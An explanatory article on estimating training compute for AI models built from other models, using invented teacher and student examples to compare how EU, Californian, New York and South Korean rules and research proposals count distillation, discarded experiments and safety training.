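# Counting training compute for AI models built from other models

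## What training compute measures, and why a derived model has several totals

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Researchers use training compute to compare models and forecast progress, and lawmakers in the European Union and in US states use it to decide which models their AI rules cover. Counting is fairly simple when a developer trains one model from scratch on text that people wrote. But many developers now build models from earlier ones. They train a small model on a large one's answers, average the weights of several models, or continue training a model that another company released. A derived model, meaning one made with the weights or outputs of earlier models, has several defensible totals for its training compute, and the largest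 can be more than ten times the smallest.

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, took about 200,000 times as many.

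### Two ways to estimate the total

A language model consists largely of parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that training adjusts. It processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer makes two passes over each token. The forward pass runs the text through the model to predict the next token. The backward pass uses the error in that prediction to calculate how to change each parameter.

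In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, 4N, because it involves two calculations of that size: one carries the error back from layer to layer, and the other finds the change to each weight. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model so that training leaves it alone. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a frozen parameter costs four operations per token instead of six, since only the weight calculation drops out. For an ordinary model the two passes together come to 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

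training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A finished model generates text without a backward pass because there is no error to learn from. For a model with N parameters, generating a token therefore takes about 2N floating-point operations, a third of the compute used to train on a token.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the text and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a detailed calculation that includes such operations and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The gap is small because only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. If developers came to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, the short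 formula would no longer be accurate enough. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, N is the number of parameters active for a given token, which can be far below the model's full size.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example for a real language model with one billion parameters, identified only as "Model H". Its developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA H100s, or 1.33 × 10^9 seconds.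 The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% instead would give about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer that knows both sets of figures can check one estimate against the other. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 67 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a large training run. Across 23 models that allowed both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whether on 32-bit or 8-bit numbers, and accepts any method that a provider believes is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size rarely matter when thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart.

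For a derived model, hardware records cover everything that ran on the developer's own chips, but they do not show which operations served which purpose. They also miss any work that another company's model did on that company's machines. The parameter formula can count the operations in each step separately, but it requires the size of every model involved and the number of tokens each one processed, which developers often treat as trade secrets.

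### Why laws use it

Compute came to stand for capability because researchers found scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the resulting model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. In a comparison of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger runs went with lower loss. Lower loss, in turn, tends to go with better results on practical tasks. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page, accordingly describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The approximation is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who defend using compute, call it a very crude proxy for risk.

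Training compute also has practical advantages for regulators. Developers plan large runs in detail, so they can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A high threshold spares small firms and university groups because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold without changing its methods will generally get a weaker model.

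Outsiders can partly check the figure. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the customer's data or model design. Such checks are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the rules it surveyed rely on developers' own figures, and that no jurisdiction had set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

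The EU uses two main thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission presumes that a model is "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is indicative, so a model with only a narrow range of abilities may not count as general-purpose. The threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, but the Commission explains on its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that they guide its enforcement, which has included fines since 2 August 2026. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The Commission can amend this number, but it is unchanged in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

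California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, set its threshold at 10^26 (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's RAISE Act now covers the same models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

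| Training compute above | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines | The model counts as general-purpose if it also generates language, or images or video from text; its provider owes documentation and a copyright policy |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk: the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
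| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | The model is a "frontier model"; most duties apply only to large developers |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same models as in California |

The first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

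### Building on earlier models

Five practices complicate the count. Four of them produce a new set of weights, and the fifth leaves the weights as they are.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or only from the teacher's written answers.

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. It includes the answers a teacher model produces for distillation, as well as textbooks, exercises and computer code that a model writes for general use in training.

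Model merging combines the weights of several models into one set, usually by some form of averaging. The original models may be snapshots from a single training run or models trained on quite different data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data than pre-training, the first long training run. The developer or anyone else with access to the weights can do it.

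Inference-time scaling means spending more computation when a model is used. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which the system picks the best.

We can compare the totals using an invented family of two models. The teacher, T, has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. The student, S, has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Both models use all their parameters for every token, so the short formula applies directly.

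| | Teacher T | Student S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Own training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cost of generating one token | 4 × 10^11 FLOP | 4 × 10^10 FLOP |

At the 2024 prices above, T's training would cost about $21 million and S's less than $2 million. As counted here, T's training compute is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and S's is well below it. The figure for S is correct only if it should include just S's own forward and backward passes, so the sections on individual techniques recalculate the family's totals for each technique.

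A derived model's total depends on which operations are counted. If S was trained on T's answers, T first had to generate them, using 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. S's training depended on those operations, but they did not change S's weights. Recital 111 includes "synthetic data generation" in cumulative compute, the Act's term for the computation used in all activities meant to enhance a model before deployment. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests including it. It is also unclear whether to count the compute used for failed experiments or for answers that the developer generated and discarded.

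**Whose operations count?** T's own training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding it to S's total gives 3.24 × 10^25, which is 13.5 times the figure in the table and puts S above the EU threshold. The argument for adding it is that some of S's abilities came from T, so S's own total understates the computation behind them. But if T taught ten students, the same 3 × 10^25 operations would appear in ten totals, although T's developer performed them only once. The combined total may also be hard to calculate, because if another company owns T and sells access to it over the internet, S's developer may not know T's size or how long it trained.

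New York's original RAISE Act also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under that law as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Under that definition, the law could cover the smaller model because of the larger one, even if the smaller model's own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended law without the distillation clause, as Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

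Definitions of training compute differ on whether to include training done after pre-training. Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. After release, another company may train it again. Heim and Koessler would stop counting at the end of pre-training, partly because measuring every later version again would be a heavy burden. According to Orrick, California's definition also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

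The answer also affects how many models are counted. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI counts the two as one model because R1 had no pre-training run of its own. It acknowledges that some policy frameworks may count each version separately.

Inference-time scaling uses additional compute after training ends. If S generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a hard question instead of a 500-token answer, it uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^13. The longer answer may well be better, but S's training compute is still 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

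## The counting conventions and the principles behind them

The figure of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for student S covers a single successful training run. A developer usually also runs small trials beforehand, abandons some branches of the main run, tests the model and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how much of this work to count. Some would count only the operations that shaped the final weights, which a developer can identify fairly easily. Others would count most of the compute used in development, so that nobody can shrink the total by calling part of the training an experiment.

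### The European Commission's rule

Article 51 of the AI Act does not specify which operations count toward cumulative compute. Recital 111 gives only examples of activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model": pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own.

In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission turned the recital into a working rule: providers should count all compute "that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission did not attempt a complete list, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. It did settle that providers should include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. It also gave examples of compute that they may leave out. Several concern particular techniques, such as the training of a teacher model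 in distillation. Others apply to almost any model:

- Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses), as long as they are purely diagnostic.
- Research that improved the model only through what people learned from it, such as a project that led to a more efficient training method.
- Repeated calculations that save memory.

The last of these can be large. Training software normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass needs them. To save memory, a developer can discard them and calculate them again. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, each token takes 8N operations instead of 6N, and training S takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations, although the resulting model is the same. Under the guidelines, S's figure stays at 2.4 × 10^24. A developer that estimates from hardware has to subtract the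 repeated work, because the chips' running time includes it.

The Commission enforces the Act according to these guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines. Its working paper for the public consultation in spring 2025 proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, a tenth of the final one, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission had based the lower threshold partly on small models that universities and non-profits trained for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. One of the examples it kept, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is above the draft threshold but below the final one.

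The July 2025 guidelines appear to be the latest version. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025 and offers no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, dates the guidelines to both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so the 2026 dates are probably mistakes. The 10^25 threshold could still change; the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

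**Two meanings of training compute.** For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission defines training compute as the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it uses cumulative compute in the broader sense of recital 111. A provider therefore compares direct compute with the 10^23 threshold and cumulative compute with the 10^25 threshold.

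The Commission does not explain the split, but this is consistent with its stated wish for conditions that are "simple to check", given how many companies have to find out whether the rules apply to them. The two figures can differ greatly when a developer generates its own training data, since generating text updates no parameters. A provider whose direct compute is somewhat below 10^25 therefore has to work out the cumulative figure to learn whether the stricter duties apply.

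**The error margin.** The Commission's 30% margin applies to the figure a provider reports. For a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total may be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. A provider can therefore report a total below the EU threshold in good faith when the true total is above it. This can happen with any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. S and T are too far from the threshold for the margin to matter.

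The Commission allows a 30% error partly because providers must make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. In practice, providers can also ignore small items, since an estimate that misses 5% of the total is still well within the margin. The margin is smaller than the average gap between the two estimation methods, but developers have better records than outsiders and should be able to estimate more accurately.

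The exact total can also matter above the threshold. A provider may try to show that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models and so presents no systemic risk. In judging that argument, the Commission will consider how far the model's cumulative compute exceeds 10^25. A counting convention that raises a model's total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 could therefore weaken the provider's case.

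### What researchers and companies have proposed

Erben and colleagues suggested a more mechanical test in their study for the Joint Research Centre. A computation counts if it updates the weights of the final model or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Suppose a model S attempts a mathematics problem during reinforcement learning. Generating the attempt updates no weights, but the compute it uses counts because the attempt depends on S's current state and the developer uses it to correct S's own mistakes. The compute another model uses to write a textbook does not count, because the textbook does not depend on S's state. The test also has a 20% significance rule, so developers do not have to track down contributions too small to matter.

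Erben and colleagues call their approach inclusion by default. A developer counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, unless clear criteria justify an exclusion. One reason to prefer this to a fixed list is that the stages of training have become harder to separate, as developers use models to write training data and let them learn from their own attempts. With a fixed list, a new technique would go uncounted until someone added it.

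The study proposes using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. For that purpose, a count can be incomplete as long as it is consistent. If every developer spends a similar share of its compute on failed experiments, leaving them out does not change which models rank highest, but it might if the shares differ widely.

The study has no legal force and does not represent the Commission's position. Its evidence is also limited, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Among the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had disclosed details of its training methods or compute use, so the study relies partly on informal discussions with AI company employees. Its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

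The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers, had already set out its position in a 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. The forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities. Until methods for that mature, it accepts compute as a useful proxy and as one of several possible triggers for evaluating a model directly. If compute only triggers an evaluation, a fairly rough count will do, because the evaluation can correct for its errors. The forum still wants clear common standards, so that safety measures are proportionate.

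Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about developers who arrange their work to stay below a threshold. They propose seven principles, some about what to count and others about how to count and report it. Under the broadest, a developer counts everything a project used, in money as well as compute. A revised version describes this as whatever is "upstream of the final AI system". They exempt openly available resources and work that serves only to reduce risk.

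Casper and colleagues agree with the Frontier Model Forum that developers should be able to use practical approximations, but they object to leaving out discarded branches, stretches of training that a developer abandons. They also point out that the forum represents industry interests. That is a reason to look closely at its exclusions, though it does not show that any of them is wrong.

### Definitions in other laws and in forecasts

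California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" in its definition of a frontier model. Counting only floating-point operations could miss some compute, since chips can do some of the arithmetic in neural networks with integers. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...".

This definition is part of a statute, so it binds developers directly, unlike the Commission's guidelines. It is also much shorter, with no mention of synthetic data, failed experiments or evaluations, and no estimation method or error margin. Its reference to the original training run, in the singular, suggests that trial runs and abandoned branches don't count. But under the definition the total "shall include" the listed items, and a court could decide that other items count too. Developers face the same open questions under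 New York's amended RAISE Act.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has wording closer to the EU's. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. The article that creates these duties does not list which operations count toward the total. The word "cumulative" suggests that more than one training run counts, but a developer cannot tell from it whether to include a failed run.

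Many forecasts of how many models will cross such thresholds use Epoch AI's database, which has no legal role. For most models, Epoch AI estimates compute from what developers publish, such as the number of parameters, the amount of data and the hardware. Developers rarely disclose how much compute failed runs used, so the estimates mostly cover successful runs. A forecast based on them will tend to undercount the models covered by a rule that counts compute from the whole project.

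### Discarded experiments

Suppose S's developer first trained 40 trial models to choose S's settings and data. Each had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so together they took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Partway through the main run, the developer tried a different mixture of data for 5 trillion tokens, disliked the result and went back to an earlier saved copy. This took another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer used the last 200 billion of S's 20 trillion tokens to train it to refuse dangerous requests, which took 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

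| Part of S's development | FLOP | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run, ordinary training | 2.376 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successful run, safety training | 2.4 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abandoned branch | 6 × 10^23 | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Small trial models | 2.4 × 10^23 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **2.4 × 10^24** | **2.4 × 10^24** | **3.2 × 10^24** |

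The whole-project total is about a third higher than the others. At the same proportions, the choice of convention would decide the EU status of any model whose successful run took between roughly 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The 30% error margin already makes that status uncertain over a similar range.

Real developers may discard far more than this. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to research, experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. If S's developer spent three times as much compute on discarded work as on the successful run, the whole-project total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, while the narrow total would still be 2.4 × 10^24.

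A developer could exploit the narrow count by training several candidates and keeping one. Suppose it trains ten versions of S in full, each on different data, and releases the best. It has used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold. If it may treat the nine rejected versions as experiments, the released model's total is 2.4 × 10^24. Ten full runs are a lot of compute to spend on choosing a model, but branching from late in a run takes much less. Ten branches of a trillion tokens each would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, half as much as training S, and the developer would count only the branch it kept.

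The Commission's guidelines do not clearly settle such cases. Providers may leave out compute whose only contribution was what people learned from it, and a developer could argue that it used the nine failures only to learn which data to use. But the Commission is stricter about discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to get the ten. By the same reasoning, the developer would have to count the compute for all ten versions of S.

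Counting everything creates a different problem, because the developer must decide which model's total should include each experiment. Suppose the 40 trial models also guided the design of four other models. If the developer adds the full 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to each of the five totals, it reports 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for work that took a fifth of that. If it divides the compute equally, each model gets 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer can lower every share by releasing a sixth model. So a developer can game a broad count too, at least when it is allowed to divide shared compute as it likes.

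Older research has no natural cut-off, because a training method that a company worked out three years ago may have helped every model it has made since. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, after any smaller experimental runs. This gives developers and regulators a date they can agree on, but it does not determine what counts as cumulative compute, since data generated before the run can still count.

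A whole-project total is in one respect easier to check than a narrow total, which depends on the developer's own labels for its runs. A cloud company's chip records alone cannot confirm those labels.

The small trials and the abandoned branch should probably be counted differently. The trials contribute only a choice of settings and data to S. They may serve several models, and leaving out runs of that size cannot hide the training of a large model. An abandoned branch or rejected candidate could have become the released model, belongs to one project, and can use as much compute as the version that succeeded. A rule that included such branches but left out small trials would put S at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also block the most obvious way around the narrow count without requiring anyone to divide years of research among models. The Commission could adopt this rule by applying its reasoning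 about discarded samples to discarded weights.

### Safety training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, as other training does. The Commission's guidelines don't exempt it, so it falls under the general rule on parameter updates. The test from Erben and colleagues gives the same result, and California's definition refers to "any" subsequent fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the EU, the compute used to train a model out of dangerous behaviour therefore counts towards the developer's total, although the compute used to test for that behaviour does not.

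Casper and colleagues would exempt compute used only to reduce risk. Without an exemption, a developer just under a threshold has a reason to cut its safety training short. The EU's classification rules do not offset this incentive. A provider cannot avoid systemic-risk status by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission holds that the risks remain and the provider must keep managing them.

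This incentive depends on how much compute safety training takes. In S it takes 1% of the total. For a model just under 10^25 FLOP, 1% is about 10^23 FLOP, while the provider's estimate may be off by 3 × 10^24. Few developers would weaken a model's safety training for so small a difference. The case for an exemption would be stronger if safety training grew to a tenth of the total or more.

An exemption would also be hard to apply. Developers often use the same reinforcement learning to make a model more helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests, and training with both aims would not qualify as work done only to reduce risk. Developers would still be tempted to classify other training as safety training. If S's developer did this with the last 4 trillion tokens, the total would fall by a fifth, and an auditor who objected would have to judge the purpose of each part of the data. Given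 safety training's likely share of compute today, counting it along with everything else seems the better rule.

It may not be the only possible reading of EU law, however. Recital 111 refers to activities *intended* to enhance a model's capabilities. Safety training has a different aim, so a provider could argue that it falls outside the recital. But a failed experiment often was an attempt to enhance capabilities, and the recital doesn't require the attempt to succeed. On both points, a literal reading is closer to Casper and colleagues' proposal than to the Commission's guidelines. If a provider challenges the Commission's count, the Court of Justice will have to decide how literally to read "intended".

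## Distillation: whether the teacher's compute belongs to the student

Distillation can raise S's total almost seventeenfold, compared with an increase of about a third from discarded experiments in the previous example. If S was distilled from T, its total might include only the compute for S's own training, or also the compute used to run T as its teacher, or the compute for T's entire training as well. The first total is well below the EU threshold for systemic risk, and the other two are above it.

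### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model's loss on each token depends on q, the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next:

ordinary loss = −log q(actual next token)

If the text reads "she poured the tea into a cup" and S gave "cup" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Any probability S gave to "mug" does not lower the loss, although "mug" would have been a sensible continuation.

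A teacher can supply this missing information. T reads the same text and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a list of perhaps 100,000 entries. Training then pushes all of S's probabilities towards T's:

distillation loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum is over every token *a*, where p is T's probability for the token and q is S's. Suppose T gives "cup" 0.7, "mug" 0.2 and "bowl" 0.1, while S gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss is 1.04. It would be at its minimum, 0.80, if S's probabilities equalled T's.

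Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine the two losses:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

At λ = 0 there is no distillation, and at λ = 1 the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities. The full version also has a small term that keeps training stable and a "temperature", which can flatten both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens matter more. Busbridge and colleagues set λ to 1 and did not flatten the probabilities, because other settings gave no clear improvement.

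With this method, T has to process every token that S trains on. T can do this in advance, but storing 100,000 probabilities for each of 20 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, would take four million terabytes. A developer can instead run T alongside S during training, or store only the hundred most likely tokens at each position, which cuts the storage by a factor of about 300.

The student can also learn from text the teacher wrote. T answers a set of questions, and S trains on the answers with the ordinary loss, as if people had written them. T writes each answer once, however often S trains on it. This method requires only T's text, so it works even if the developer can reach T only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model over the internet.

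In both methods S trains on text it did not write. When it writes on its own, an early mistake can lead it into situations that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having S write the answers during training. T computes its own probabilities at each token of those answers, and training moves S's probabilities closer to T's. S therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a model a single score for a whole answer.

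| Method | What T does | T's FLOP per token | S's FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Reads S's training text | 4 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| Written answers | Writes the text | 4 × 10^11, once | 1.2 × 10^11 each time S trains on it |
| On-policy | Reads what S wrote | 4 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^11, including writing |

T uses about the same number of operations to read a token as to write one, though writing is slower because T produces tokens one at a time. The methods differ more in how many tokens T processes. Pre-training on full probabilities can require T to process all 20 trillion of S's tokens, while the other two methods typically come after pre-training and involve far fewer. For 100 billion tokens of on-policy distillation, T would use 4 × 10^22 FLOP and S 1.6 × 10^22, which together add about 2% to S's pre-training compute.

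### Three costs

Busbridge and colleagues split the compute behind a distilled model into the student's training, the teacher's forward passes and the teacher's training. With the short formula from the first section, this gives

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + u × 2 × N_T × D_S + v × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameters, and D_S and D_T are their training tokens. Setting u to 1 includes the teacher's forward passes, and setting v to 1 includes its training. If S learned from T's full probabilities throughout its pre-training, S's training took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, T's forward passes took 8 × 10^24 and T's training took 3 × 10^25.

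| Who pays for the teacher | u | v | S's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other uses of T cover all its costs | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| T already exists, and the developer runs it for S | 1 | 0 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| The developer has to train T, but many students share its stored probabilities | 0 | 1 | 3.24 × 10^25 |
| The developer has to train T and run it for S alone | 1 | 1 | 4.04 × 10^25 |

Teacher T's forward passes use more than three times as much compute as student S's training. A forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step on a model of the same size, so any teacher more than three times as large as its student uses more compute in its forward passes than the student uses in training.

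The total of 1.04 × 10^25 is 4% above the EU threshold, a gap much smaller than the Commission's 30% error margin. If the developer used T for 19 trillion tokens and trained S in the ordinary way on the last trillion, the total would be exactly 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk applies only above that number.

The values of u and v can also be fractions. If T teaches ten students like S and the developer divides T's training compute equally among them, each student is assigned 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.34 × 10^25. A company might sensibly spread the cost this way in its accounts, but the result makes less sense as a measure of capability, because S learns just as much from T whether or not T has nine other students.

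### Which costs the rules include

| Rule | T's forward passes | T's training | S's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, if S is a separate model | Probably | No | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| European Commission, if S and T are one model | Probably | Yes | 4.04 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Yes | No | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, if S's developer trained T | Yes | Yes | 4.04 × 10^25 |
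| Casper and colleagues, if T is another company's open model | Yes | No | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| California and New York | Unclear | Probably not | 2.4 × 10^24 or 1.04 × 10^25 |

The European Commission lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that providers need not count. It does not mention the parent model's forward passes during distillation, but they probably count, because the general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities and none of the listed exclusions fits them. Providers also have to count the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, which include those that produce T's written answers if the developer keeps the answers private. It would be odd to count T's compute when it writes text but not when it outputs full probabilities, which give S more information for the same compute. The general rule would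 still apply if a provider argued that probabilities are not "data" or that the Commission's exclusions are only examples.

#### When one company makes both models

In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, however, the Commission notes that techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats anything the same provider develops "downstream of this large pre-training run" as part of the same model's lifecycle. If S is a downstream development of T, the two are one model. T's 3 × 10^25 FLOP then count as that model's own training, and S has systemic-risk status regardless of its separate total.

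The two passages are compatible if the exclusion is meant for students that have a large pre-training run of their own. The Commission describes such a run as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. S's training on 20 trillion tokens fits that description, so S is probably a new model whose total excludes T's training. A developer could instead remove parts of T and train the rest on a few hundred billion tokens until it worked well again. That student would have no pre-training run of its own and would belong to T's lifecycle. It would also contain some of T's weights, and the guidelines have a separate rule that counts the training behind reused weights.

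Some doubt remains, because the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission evidently expected a teacher and its student to sometimes be the same model. Taken literally, the phrase would let a provider leave out T's training even then. But that training directly updated the model's weights, and the Commission wants all such compute included. The phrase is more likely meant to prevent double counting, so that when a model teaches a later version of itself, its training isn't counted again as the teacher's.

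The answer matters most if a company keeps T for internal use and releases only S. Suppose S had trained on 10 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. S would total 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP as a separate model, well below the EU threshold, but would be far above it as part of T's lifecycle. A competitor that distilled T in the same way would not face this question, because paragraph 23 covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf.

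The law firm DLA Piper wrote in its summary of the guidelines that distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". Small versions of a general-purpose model would therefore remain general-purpose models. This is right for quantised versions, which store the original weights with fewer digits, but the annex to the guidelines contradicts it for distilled models. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and even the broader cumulative count excludes the training of parent models. Paragraph 23 would support the firm's reading only in some cases where the same provider made both models.

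The two readings give different results for very small students. Training a model with 500 million parameters on 20 trillion tokens, of which T wrote only a tiny part, takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That puts the model below the 10^23 threshold under the annex, but far above it if T's training counts. The threshold is only indicative, so even under the annex the model could be general-purpose if it performed a wide range of tasks well.

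#### What the researchers would count

Erben and colleagues would count only the inference compute for a frozen teacher, one that is no longer learning. They would count the training compute of both models if the two train together and adapt to each other.

Erben and colleagues' advice on frozen teachers does not follow neatly from their own test, which is whether an input depends on the model's current state. On-policy distillation clearly meets this test, because T processes text that S has just written. But when T processes a fixed text, its probabilities don't depend on S at all, and a developer could store them for other students. Erben and colleagues count the compute for these probabilities anyway. They would not count the compute for written answers, which they treat as reusable synthetic data. A developer could therefore have T write 20 trillion tokens of training text instead of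 computing probabilities for 20 trillion existing ones. T would perform the same 8 × 10^24 operations, but S's total would drop from 1.04 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems they leave open.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training because they see it as integral to the student's development. They exempt open models that a developer gets for free from someone else, partly because records of how those models were made are often missing and partly because anyone can use them. S's total then depends on where T came from. With no further rule, a company could remove 3 × 10^25 FLOP from the count by publishing its own teacher shortly before distilling it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example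 in the six months before work on the new model began.

#### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature took another approach, which covered distilled models without adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. A separate clause covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier Senate version had no $5 million minimum, so a distilled model could have counted as a "frontier model" however little its compute cost.

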